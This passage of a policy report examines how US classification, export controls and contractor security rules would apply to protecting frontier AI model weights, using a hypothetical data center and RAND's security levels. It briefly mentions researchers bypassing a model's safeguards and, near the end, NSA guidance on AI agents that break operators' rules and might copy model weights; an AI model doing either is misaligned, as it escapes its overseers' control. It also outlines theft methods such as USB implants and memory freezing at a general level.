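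The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property but requires it to pay the owner. The Invention Secrecy Act already lets inventors claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order, and Congress could include a similar provision for weights. Paying would be difficult because compensation for a leading commercial model could be many billions of dollars.

### The January 2025 export rule

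The ownership test doesn't apply to export controls, which cover private goods and technology that could help a foreign military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licenses.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on its control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send abroad the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse a license for most destinations. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy and that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model. The rule excluded published weights and models no more capable than the best published ones, since a thief would gain little from those.

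An exception allowed exports without a license to companies based in the United States or 18 allies and partners, as long as the weights did not go to certain countries, including China. The exporter first had to ensure that the recipient had adopted specified security measures to reduce the risk of diversion. The rule's site-security conditions therefore applied to the place that received the weights. The rule did not require an American developer that kept its weights in the United States to hire guards or strengthen its building, because the developer was not exporting them.

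These conditions had little practical effect. Recipients had until January 15, 2026 to meet them, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule that replaced it is about computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting American chips in other countries' data centers. This is a different problem from weight theft, because a Chinese company that rents chips this way can train its own model without stealing anyone's weights.

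### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department can also restrict a single company by sending it a letter. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person is, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

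The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which might have exposed the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos 5 model. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses the bypass revealed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

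The order was much broader than the 2025 rule, which had let developers sell access to models over the internet and had exempted foreign employees of American companies. The June letter covered both online access and foreign employees. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so Anthropic needed a license even for some of its own staff. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut down both models for everyone.

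Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter he credited Anthropic with addressing the risks. On June 30, he lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

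The published accounts don't suggest that Anthropic had to protect its weights differently during those 18 days. Neither Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) nor Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions a requirement for guards, alarms or secure rooms. The license requirement might have made Anthropic more careful about which employees could access the weights, but it would have done little to stop a thief.

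#### Doubts about the legal basis

The letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. Mayer Brown considers the application of both to an AI model new, and points out several weaknesses:

- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
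- Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.
- The military-intelligence rule names specific countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere.

These doubts are mostly about customers' use of a model over the internet. Sending a copy of the weights to another country looks much more like an ordinary export, so the government would have a stronger case for restricting it.

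An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, though the directive's withdrawal may have left little for the court to decide. Members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its authority. At a July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). So Commerce could presumably act just as quickly again.

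### A secret benchmark for private models

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary process for testing frontier models. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

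"Classified" describes the testing process. The government designs the tests and writes up the results, so both easily meet the ownership test. The weights remain the company's unclassified property even if the NSA designates the model, much as in the Navy's testing of Larkfield's private sonar model.

The order also bars using any of its provisions to justify mandatory licensing or approval of models (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). Commerce still demanded that Anthropic get an export license, relying on its existing powers rather than the order.

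Secrecy about the tests could make it harder for a developer to know what it needs to protect. Hickok warns in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that developers' own staff may not learn the results if they have no clearances. Constantin reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents. The framework could contain security conditions for developers that join, but a developer would have accepted those conditions, and they would not make its weights classified.

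A developer that wanted to keep a Secret report of its test results at its own office would have to follow the same storage rules as Larkfield. Those rules would not apply to the tested model's weights, even if the weights were in the same building.

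## What would such a regime change in the armed protection of weights?

If the government classified a developer's weights as Top Secret under a contract, the Pentagon could require alarms, approve the people who respond to them and inspect the building. The contractor rules would not give guards new weapons or legal powers, or require any federal force to come to their aid. Export controls would change armed protection even less. Most known ways to steal weights involve hacking, suppliers or people with legitimate access, so armed attack is a small part of the problem.

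### One data center, before and after

Corvane, a hypothetical frontier developer, owns a data center outside Dallas with a fence, cameras and locked server halls. A security company supplies two unarmed guards per shift, who call the county sheriff if there is trouble. The Defense Department then pays Corvane to train a model for military planning, and an official classifies the weights as Top Secret. The classification is probably lawful because the department paid for the training.

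Corvane obtains a facility clearance and keeps the weights in one hall, which becomes an open storage area. The table compares the four parts of armed protection before and after this change. It also covers a case where the weights are unclassified but export-controlled.

| | Before the contract | Top Secret under a contract | Export control only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on site | Two, by Corvane's choice | No fixed number, but a 5-minute limit may make them necessary | Corvane's choice |
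| Weapons | What Texas law and Corvane allow | The same, unless the contract requires armed guards | The same as before |
| Legal powers | A private person's | The same | The same |
| Reinforcements | The sheriff, with no time limit | Approved responders within 5 or 15 minutes | The sheriff, with no time limit |

### What Corvane would gain

The responders would be better vetted. Guards from Corvane's own alarm station would need Secret clearances. That is one level below the weights' classification, but the government would have investigated the guards, so a foreign intelligence service would find it harder to get its own recruit hired. The gain is smaller with a commercial station, whose guards may be uncleared.

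The time limits would also be enforceable. Before the contract, a slow response was a matter between Corvane and its guard company. Now DCSA can refuse to approve the hall or withdraw its approval, in which case Corvane could not keep the weights there. This threat would work well against an ordinary contractor, but it might work less well against Corvane if the military depended on the model and no other company could supply one. The limits are also fairly loose, given the 80 percent rule and DCSA's power to extend them.

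Inspectors would visit and could check the alarm records, the locks and the guards' clearances. They might notice a broken camera like the one at Y-12. But reviews are infrequent, and Part 117 does not require mock attacks, so inspectors could find that Corvane follows the rules without learning whether its guards could stop anyone.

The government might pay for some of this. Federal purchasing rules generally treat guards' wages, uniforms and equipment as allowable costs. Corvane could charge the Pentagon a fair share of them under a contract that reimburses costs, but would have to include them in its bid for a fixed-price contract. If the same guards also protect Corvane's commercial servers, Corvane would have to pay for that share itself.

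Thieves could face heavier penalties, mainly if they work for a foreign government. Stealing a trade secret already carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The maximum sentence for gathering defense information is no higher, but passing it to a foreign government can bring life in prison or death. Even these penalties would hardly deter a hacker who never enters the United States.

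### What would stay the same

Suppose four armed intruders cut through Corvane's fence at 3 a.m. The guards can make arrests and use force only as Texas law allowed before the contract, even if an intruder is leaving with weights marked Top Secret.

A guard who shoots the wrong person also gets no new protection from lawsuits. Federal contractors have a defense when they are sued for doing what the government lawfully told them to do, but Corvane could hardly use it because Part 117 contains no instruction for guards to use force.

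The guards might have handguns, if the contract requires them to be armed. They could not get machine guns, because Corvane has no nuclear license. The uranium plant at Erwin must prepare for a specified attacker and keep a tactical team. Corvane would have to do neither, and it could decide that two guards are enough and still comply.

No federal force is required to respond to an attack. Sheriff's deputies would probably arrive first, and the FBI would investigate afterward. If the attack left Top Secret drives in the wreckage, the military might declare a national defense area and seal off the building, but that would take hours or days to arrange, too late to help the guards during the attack.

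The Pentagon could close some of these gaps through the contract, by specifying the number of guards, requiring them to carry guns, describing the attackers they must be ready for and staging exercises. Giving the guards powers of arrest, broader authority to use force or immunity from third parties' lawsuits would take legislation.

### Export controls without classification

Now suppose Corvane trained the model with its own money, and the Commerce Department requires a license to export the weights. Corvane would have to control which foreign employees and customers could receive them. It would not need a facility clearance, an approved storage area or cleared responders, and DCSA would not inspect the building. Any security conditions in the license would probably apply to the recipient's site, as in the January 2025 rule.

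Heavier penalties are the main gain. A willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a thief who sent controlled weights abroad could face a longer sentence than someone convicted only of gathering defense information. But this applies only to weights under an export control, and the general control on weights is no longer in force.

### Could anyone arrive in time?

The contractor rules were written with paper and equipment in mind. This example of how the time limits work for weights uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters take up 1 terabyte.

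A thief who copies the file at 1 gigabyte a second needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Responders would find 30 percent of it copied if they arrived after 5 minutes, and 90 percent if they arrived after 15.

| Copying speed | Time for the whole file | Copied after 5 minutes | Copied after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3% | 9% |
| 1 gigabyte a second | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 30% | 90% |
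| 10 gigabytes a second | 1 minute 40 seconds | All | All |

These figures assume that copying starts when the alarm sounds. A thief would first have to find the right servers, connect to them and get past their access controls, which gives the guards more time. But large models are often spread over several machines, and a group of thieves could copy from all of them at once.

It is unclear how much 90 percent of a model is worth. The incomplete file would probably not work as it is, but a well-funded laboratory might be able to repair it with further training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND on the theft of weights, leaves open a similar question about whether part of a model would be useful to someone who reconstructs the weights by sending the model many queries.

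Even a guard who arrives during the theft may be unable to stop it. An uncleared guard from a commercial station may have to wait outside for someone with a clearance, as at Larkfield, while the copying continues.

#### Taking the drive

A 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a thief can pull one out of a server in seconds. Neither time limit would prevent this. Encryption might make the stolen drive useless if the key is stored elsewhere, so good encryption probably matters more than an extra guard for this kind of theft.

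Encryption protects weights less well against someone who can reach a running machine. RAND warns that an intruder can leave behind a device that records passwords or takes control of the machine later, and that a USB cable with a hidden chip for this purpose costs as little as $180. The weights are also usually unencrypted in a chip's memory while the model runs. Skilled attackers have recovered data by freezing ordinary computer memory with liquid nitrogen.

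In some cases, limiting how fast data can leave the network would help more than a faster guard response. At 1 megabyte a second, copying the same file would take more than 11 days. But the limit only works if the thief sends the weights out through the network. A thief in the hall with his own drive may be able to connect at a point where the limit doesn't apply.

### How much of the threat is armed?

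RAND's report is the origin of the security levels that much of the AI industry now uses. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Seven involve physical access:

- walking up to a sensitive machine, for example by posing as a cleaner;
- leaving infected USB sticks or similar devices for employees to find;
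- getting at employees' devices elsewhere, such as in a hotel room;
- defeating digital locks, cameras or alarms;
- breaking into specially protected hardware;
- an armed break-in;
- a military takeover.

Only the last two require an armed group or an army. The other 31 methods include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or blackmailing employees. The count does not measure how likely each method is, and one successful raid could be enough to lose the weights. Still, a developer that spent most of its security budget on armed guards would leave itself open to most of these methods.

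According to RAND, an armed break-in is costlier and riskier for a state than quieter methods, and easier to trace, because the people who carry it out need training and resources. At least one ordinary data center has had such a break-in. Robbers in Chicago incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment, apparently for the hardware itself, in the facility's fourth break-in in two years.

RAND's example of a military takeover comes from Myanmar's 2021 coup, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. A private guard force could not be expected to stop an army.

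#### What the five levels ask of guards

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe increasingly capable attackers and the protection that experts think a developer needs against them. The guarding becomes stricter at each level.

| Level | Attackers | Guarding of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | What cloud providers normally have |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, with entry for authorized people only and a log of visitors |
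| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Guarded or locked at all times, with frequent searches for intruders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | More guarding, no devices near the weights, and tests of physical security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Significantly more guarding, supervised access for everyone and rigorous device inspections |

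RAND's overview of the levels does not specify weapons, legal powers or the number of guards at any level. It describes the levels as a guide for security teams and explicitly not a complete standard.

RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence at SL5, its highest level. The government's existing rules for such protection are much more specific about rooms, alarms and vetting than about armed defense, so a developer could meet that part of SL5 and still have guards with no more power than Corvane's.

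### What newer designs require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026), is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

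The draft describes its attacker more clearly than Part 117 does, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. This mainly describes hackers and spies. The draft includes physical intrusion among the attacker's methods but, unlike the nuclear rules, does not specify how many armed people might break in.

Its physical rules are based on those for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure with shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Windows and wireless devices are generally forbidden. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that keeps anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and they must escort everyone else.

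Responders have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Weights in running servers seem closer to material in the open. The ordinary contractor rules would allow Corvane 15 minutes for its server hall if it has security-in-depth, so the draft could be stricter in practice.

The draft's section on physical protection does not require armed guards or discuss their powers. This omission is weak evidence that the task force thinks armed guards are unnecessary, because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company can hire guards much faster than it can build a shielded server hall.

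The contractor regime would be stronger than the draft in one respect, because DCSA would be an outside check on Corvane. The draft lets a developer's own security chief or site security manager approve its secure rooms, and lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. An outside inspector has less reason than the developer's own staff to overlook a problem that is expensive to fix.

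#### Data centers that only run models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes another design, for buildings that run finished models without training new ones. These purpose-built SL5 sites would be divided into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. The designers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

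RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It now claims that developers could build these sites with proven technology, at least for a narrow set of uses. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It does not propose them for running a public chatbot.

RAND's summary of the design does not mention a guard force, but the design would make guarding easier because a small building that few people need to enter requires fewer patrols than a large commercial campus. It would suit Corvane's military model, since the Pentagon presumably has a limited number of users and could tolerate slow software updates.

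### Attacks on AI sites in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on AI companies and data centers have become a real problem, but no known case seems to have been an armed attempt to steal weights. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat, but no attack followed.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas after he went to the company's headquarters. He threatened, in front of the security staff, to set the place on fire and hurt anyone in it, according to court documents cited in The Straits Times' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. Officers found incendiary devices and kerosene on him. He also allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair, according to *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail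 thrown* (Henrys, 2026).

He faces federal charges and two counts of attempted murder. The case had not reached trial in July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

A facility clearance would have made little difference. Its physical security rules protect classified material at approved sites and do not cover an executive's home. RAND's SL5 does include protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. At the headquarters, company security and the city police seem to have been enough against one man with a chair and firebombs.

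#### Drones

The most destructive attacks came from the air. On March 1, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and alleged that the sites supported enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026).

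Fire suppression systems caused water damage on top of the damage from the drones. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to data that existed only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers could resume work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

Ukraine struck three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that one was a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, the country's largest, and that the attack knocked several parts of the campus offline. Data Center Dynamics' *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a strike on another, in Vladimir. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the three sites housed Yandex's supercomputers, whose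 American-designed chips Russia will find hard to replace.

These sites also host ordinary cloud services, and the attackers were at war with the countries involved or their allies, so the attacks are a poor guide to the risk in Texas. But they show a limit of guards on the ground, however they are armed. In the United States, a private guard generally cannot lawfully shoot down or jam a drone, and Corvane's contract would not change that.

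#### An alleged bug inside OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging the company's San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI has fired him. The FBI says he is a Saudi national, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The charges are still allegations.

If they are true, armed guards at the door would not have helped, because he had a badge. Searching for unauthorized devices, which RAND recommends from SL3 upward, might have helped. A microphone is a poor tool for stealing weights, although it can pick up passwords or discussions of how a company trains its models.

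Developers may care as much about those training methods as about the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways such methods could leak. These include casual conversations and conference talks, which guards can't prevent even if they can stop someone from carrying out a server.

### Where the contractor rules fit badly

#### Sabotage

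The contractor rules are mostly about keeping information from unauthorized people. Someone could damage Corvane's data center without seeing anything classified, by attacking its transformers or cooling equipment, which may be outside the approved hall. That equipment holds no secrets, so the storage rules do not require alarms on it or a response time.

Sabotage might become more attractive as models improve. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that a rival who had caught up would have less reason to steal weights and more reason to disrupt a competitor's work. If AI systems were speeding up AI research, a delay of weeks could matter a great deal. This threat is speculative, but better secrecy would not solve it.

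A saboteur could also alter the weights or training data without anybody noticing. Part 117's rules on cleared staff and computers would help with this, but a faster armed response would not. The SL5 draft addresses this more directly because it aims to keep models accurate and available as well as secret. It uses different parts of the intelligence room rules depending on whether a developer is worried mainly about theft or also about sabotage.

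#### Copies in many places

Corvane's military model can stay in one hall. A commercial developer normally keeps copies of its weights at several data centers so that it can serve many customers and recover from failures. If the government classified those weights, every copy would need approved storage and cleared staff.

Staffing two guard posts around the clock at each of ten sites would take at least 84 guards working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or sick leave. A company that spends billions on computing may be able to afford that, but it might have more trouble finding ten sites where responders can reliably arrive within 5 minutes.

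One weakly protected copy of the weights could defeat the whole arrangement. RAND's 38 methods of stealing weights include taking a less secure copy, and Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. If Corvane adapted its commercial model for the Pentagon, only the adapted version might be classified. A thief could then steal the original from a commercial site instead of the guarded hall, and might still get most of what he wanted.

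The SL5 draft would keep each system with direct access to protected weights within a single building. Large transfers between buildings would have to go on encrypted drives. This would make theft over the network harder, but it would also create a new target because someone would have to transport the drives. The SL5 draft also acknowledges that the rule might make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites.

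Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes them easier to guard but can make sabotage harder to recover from. The customers who recovered best from the strikes on Amazon's data centers had backups elsewhere.

#### Shared buildings

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. If Corvane rented its hall, the landlord's employees might control the doors, power, cooling and cameras, and other tenants' staff might use the same corridors. Corvane's clearance would not cover the landlord, so the landlord might need its own, or Corvane would have to keep the landlord's workers out or escort them.

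A locked room in a shared building is normal for paper files, but the equivalent for thousands of connected chips is less clear. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether to separate protected weights by rack, room or building, or how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. These choices would also affect the guards, who can control everyone who enters a separate building but may have to let strangers walk up to the wall of the protected hall in a shared one.

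The size of the Kaluga campus is another problem. It covers 1.4 million square feet, so a guard at the gate could still be several minutes from an alarm on the far side. DCSA and Corvane would have to agree on where responders must be to count as having arrived.

#### Uncleared and foreign staff

Normally, only US citizens can get a security clearance. A foreign engineer can sometimes get limited access to Secret information, but not to Top Secret. Frontier developers employ many foreigners, some probably in jobs that would be hard to fill with anyone else. Thiergart's informal impression in 2025 was that foreigners made up an extremely high share of technical staff, and that US clearances took too long for the industry.

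Corvane could get around this by having a small team of cleared citizens work on the military model while foreign colleagues continue to develop the commercial one. Classifying the company's main model would be much more disruptive, because the people who built it might suddenly be unable to enter the hall or fix a fault.

The SL5 draft instead has five levels of vetting that the company would run itself. It leaves open how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard, and whether private vetting is enough against a capable state. A government clearance would probably be a stronger check on an American employee, since investigators can use records that a private company cannot see. The contractor system would exclude a foreign employee who is ineligible for Top Secret access from the work, however trustworthy that person is.

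## What security help do AI developers get now, and what has been proposed?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to hold facility clearances already, and federal agencies offer developers threat intelligence, testing and advice on a voluntary basis. No known federal program supplies developers with armed guards or gives developers' own guards new powers. Several writers want the government to treat the most capable models as state secrets. They worry mainly about spies, hackers and disloyal employees, and say little about armed protection.

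### Which developers have clearances

DCSA does not publish a list of the companies it has cleared, so the best public evidence of which AI developers are cleared comes from job ads. Anthropic's *PERSEC Management Specialist* ad, online in August 2026, describes a team that "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances." The new employee would handle staff clearances for contracts with the military and intelligence agencies, some of which involve SCI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, but the company seems to have kept its clearances, unless the ad was out of date.

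Anthropic was apparently still seeking a clearance in early 2025, when it advertised for a *Head of Public Sector Security* who could guide the company through the process. It has also advertised for a *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, offering $220,000 to $340,000 for someone with at least ten years' experience and a current Top Secret clearance. At Larkfield, the head of operations serves as FSO alongside her main job.

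OpenAI has a similar team. Its 2025 job ad for a *Head of Industrial Security* covers building classified facilities to the intelligence community's standards and working with DCSA. Its ad for an *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* lists expert knowledge of Part 117 as a qualification. The company also recruits people to run security for its SCI and special access programs (*Senior Special Programs Security Manager*) and to manage employees' clearances (*Personnel Security Specialist*). Google almost certainly holds clearances too, since it has a 2022 Pentagon contract to provide cloud services up to the Top Secret level.

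These clearances may do very little to protect commercial weights. A company can have a cleared office in Washington where staff read Secret documents, and keep its weights in an ordinary data center in another state. The ads don't show which buildings are cleared or what is in them.

Some copies of the weights are on classified networks. In June 2025, Anthropic announced special models for agencies with such networks. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, in addition to the copy at Los Alamos. The government protects those copies, but not the ones that serve the public.

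### Security that developers buy themselves

Developers have responded to espionage mostly by hiring. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that most of these jobs pay from $200,000 to about $500,000. OpenAI has a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, on its board, and Anthropic has a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council.

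Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit employees, and such recruitment is probably a more urgent problem for AI developers than an armed raid. But these former officers can't give a developer access to the government's secret records on a job applicant, and their past service gives them no police powers.

Anthropic advertised a job, *Data Center Physical Security Lead*, paying up to $435,000 a year plus equity. The work is to design layers of protection for data centers built to Anthropic's specifications. The company described the job as "Not managing guards and cameras," so someone else presumably manages the guards, perhaps the landlord or a security company.

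### Testing with classified data

Developers also need cleared staff for some safety tests. The Commerce Department's AI center has had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024. In *Beyond Corporate Promises*, the Georgetown University research center CSET describes evaluations that use classified datasets to measure a model's chemical and biological risks.

Suppose a government scientist asks Corvane's model a question about a pathogen, and the correct answer is classified Secret. If the model answers correctly, Corvane needs to fix a problem that its uncleared engineers may not be allowed to see in full. A cleared employee can read the results and tell colleagues what to fix in unclassified terms. Anthropic's ad for a facility security officer links the job to this kind of testing with agencies.

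The NSA has a large role in the newer voluntary testing program that Executive Order 14409 set up. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. Testing helps the government learn how dangerous a stolen model would be, but it doesn't make the model harder to steal. If a developer hands over its weights for the tests, there is one more copy to protect.

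### Classified warnings without a classified contract

A developer with no classified contract might still receive classified warnings. Section 117.22 of the contractor rules covers a Department of Homeland Security program, based on a 2015 executive order on cybersecurity, for sharing classified information with companies that run critical infrastructure. The department can find a company eligible if it has an agreement with the program, so the company does not need a sponsor like the shipbuilder that sponsored Larkfield.

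AI is not one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but information technology is, and a frontier developer could reasonably claim to belong to it. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has also described digital infrastructure as critical infrastructure. His group formed a committee on protecting such infrastructure at its first meeting, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The Department of Homeland Security could therefore probably admit an AI company, although no frontier developer seems to have announced joining this way.

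The benefit would be narrow. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group was studying Corvane's data center in Dallas, the department could tell Corvane's cleared staff, and Corvane could then hire more guards. But the eligibility is not a facility clearance, so Corvane could not use it to take on classified contracts. Corvane would have to protect only the warning to the government's standard, not its model weights, which would remain ordinary company property.

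### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump offered developers broader help on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
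- joint exercises in which experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint research on security that companies could not do alone;
- better physical and cyber security at data centers;
- technical support like that for defense contractors.

Help with vetting could be valuable because the government has records that a company can't see. The memorandum does not explain how an agency would vet someone who does no classified work, or whether the company would learn more than a yes or no.

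The memorandum covers physical security in a single phrase. An agency could use it to inspect a site, describe the likely attackers or suggest where to put barriers. The memorandum contains nothing on guards, their weapons or their powers of arrest, and it does not change agencies' legal authority. Companies have no right to any of this help, so Corvane could ask the NSA to inspect its fence but could not sue if the NSA refused.

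The same memorandum directs agencies to plan new AI computing facilities with "high security requirements," if Congress provides the money. Such a facility could be much better protected than Corvane's data center, but it would be for national security work.

#### After the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. No agency appears to have announced a partnership that pays for guards or strengthens a particular developer's buildings. Some cooperation could be secret, and companies have good reason not to disclose where their security was weak.

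The visible results are mostly new offices and advice. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes an NSA reorganization with a new AI center, due to be fully working in January 2027. It also describes a CIA office for corporate partnerships that had already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. These changes are meant at least as much to bring AI into the agencies as to protect the companies.

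On October 16, the NSA (2026) and two other agencies published practices for handling AI incidents. The practices include strict limits on network access, rapid ways to shut an AI agent down, drills and outside auditors. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they are voluntary and deal with AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to. One concern is that an agent might copy model weights. Stricter network limits would also hinder some people trying to steal them.

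### Security rules in Pentagon contracts

Congress ordered more binding measures in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it buys and to put them into its contracts. The standards must address theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, and should give the most capable systems the most protection.

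The Pentagon could use the standards to tighten the guarding of Corvane's data center even if the weights were unclassified, because the standards would depend on the contract rather than classification. But the act leaves the details to the Pentagon, and a developer could avoid the standards by not selling to it.

### RAND's four options

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a regime works less well if it lacks capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or real penalties.

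They then compared four options for AI:

| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
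| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, so the difference between "medium" and "medium to low" shouldn't carry much weight. The broad order is plausible, because a company will accept an expensive rule more readily if it can't opt out.

Most of what Trump offered in the June memorandum matches the last option, which Mitch and colleagues rate lowest for security. Under that option, the government would share intelligence, help set standards and let developers use its vetting programs and penetration testers, who try to break into a system with the owner's permission.

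A facility clearance is more like authorization for federal use, in that companies accept the rules because they want the government's business. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies will stay away if a regime like this is too strict, which is a bigger problem with AI developers than with shipbuilders. A shipbuilder has few customers besides the Navy, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

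Government-enforced standards would resemble the rules for private nuclear plants. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, test their defenses and, if necessary, suspend their operations. Congress would have to create the institute and keep it authorized. The federal program for securing chemical plants against terrorists, for example, lapsed in July 2023 when lawmakers failed to renew it.

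The comparison does not cover who guards the building or what powers the guards have. In principle, a law creating the first option could include a provision like section 161A on guards' weapons or section 161k on arrests. The other three options give Congress no natural occasion to add one.

### The case for more government control

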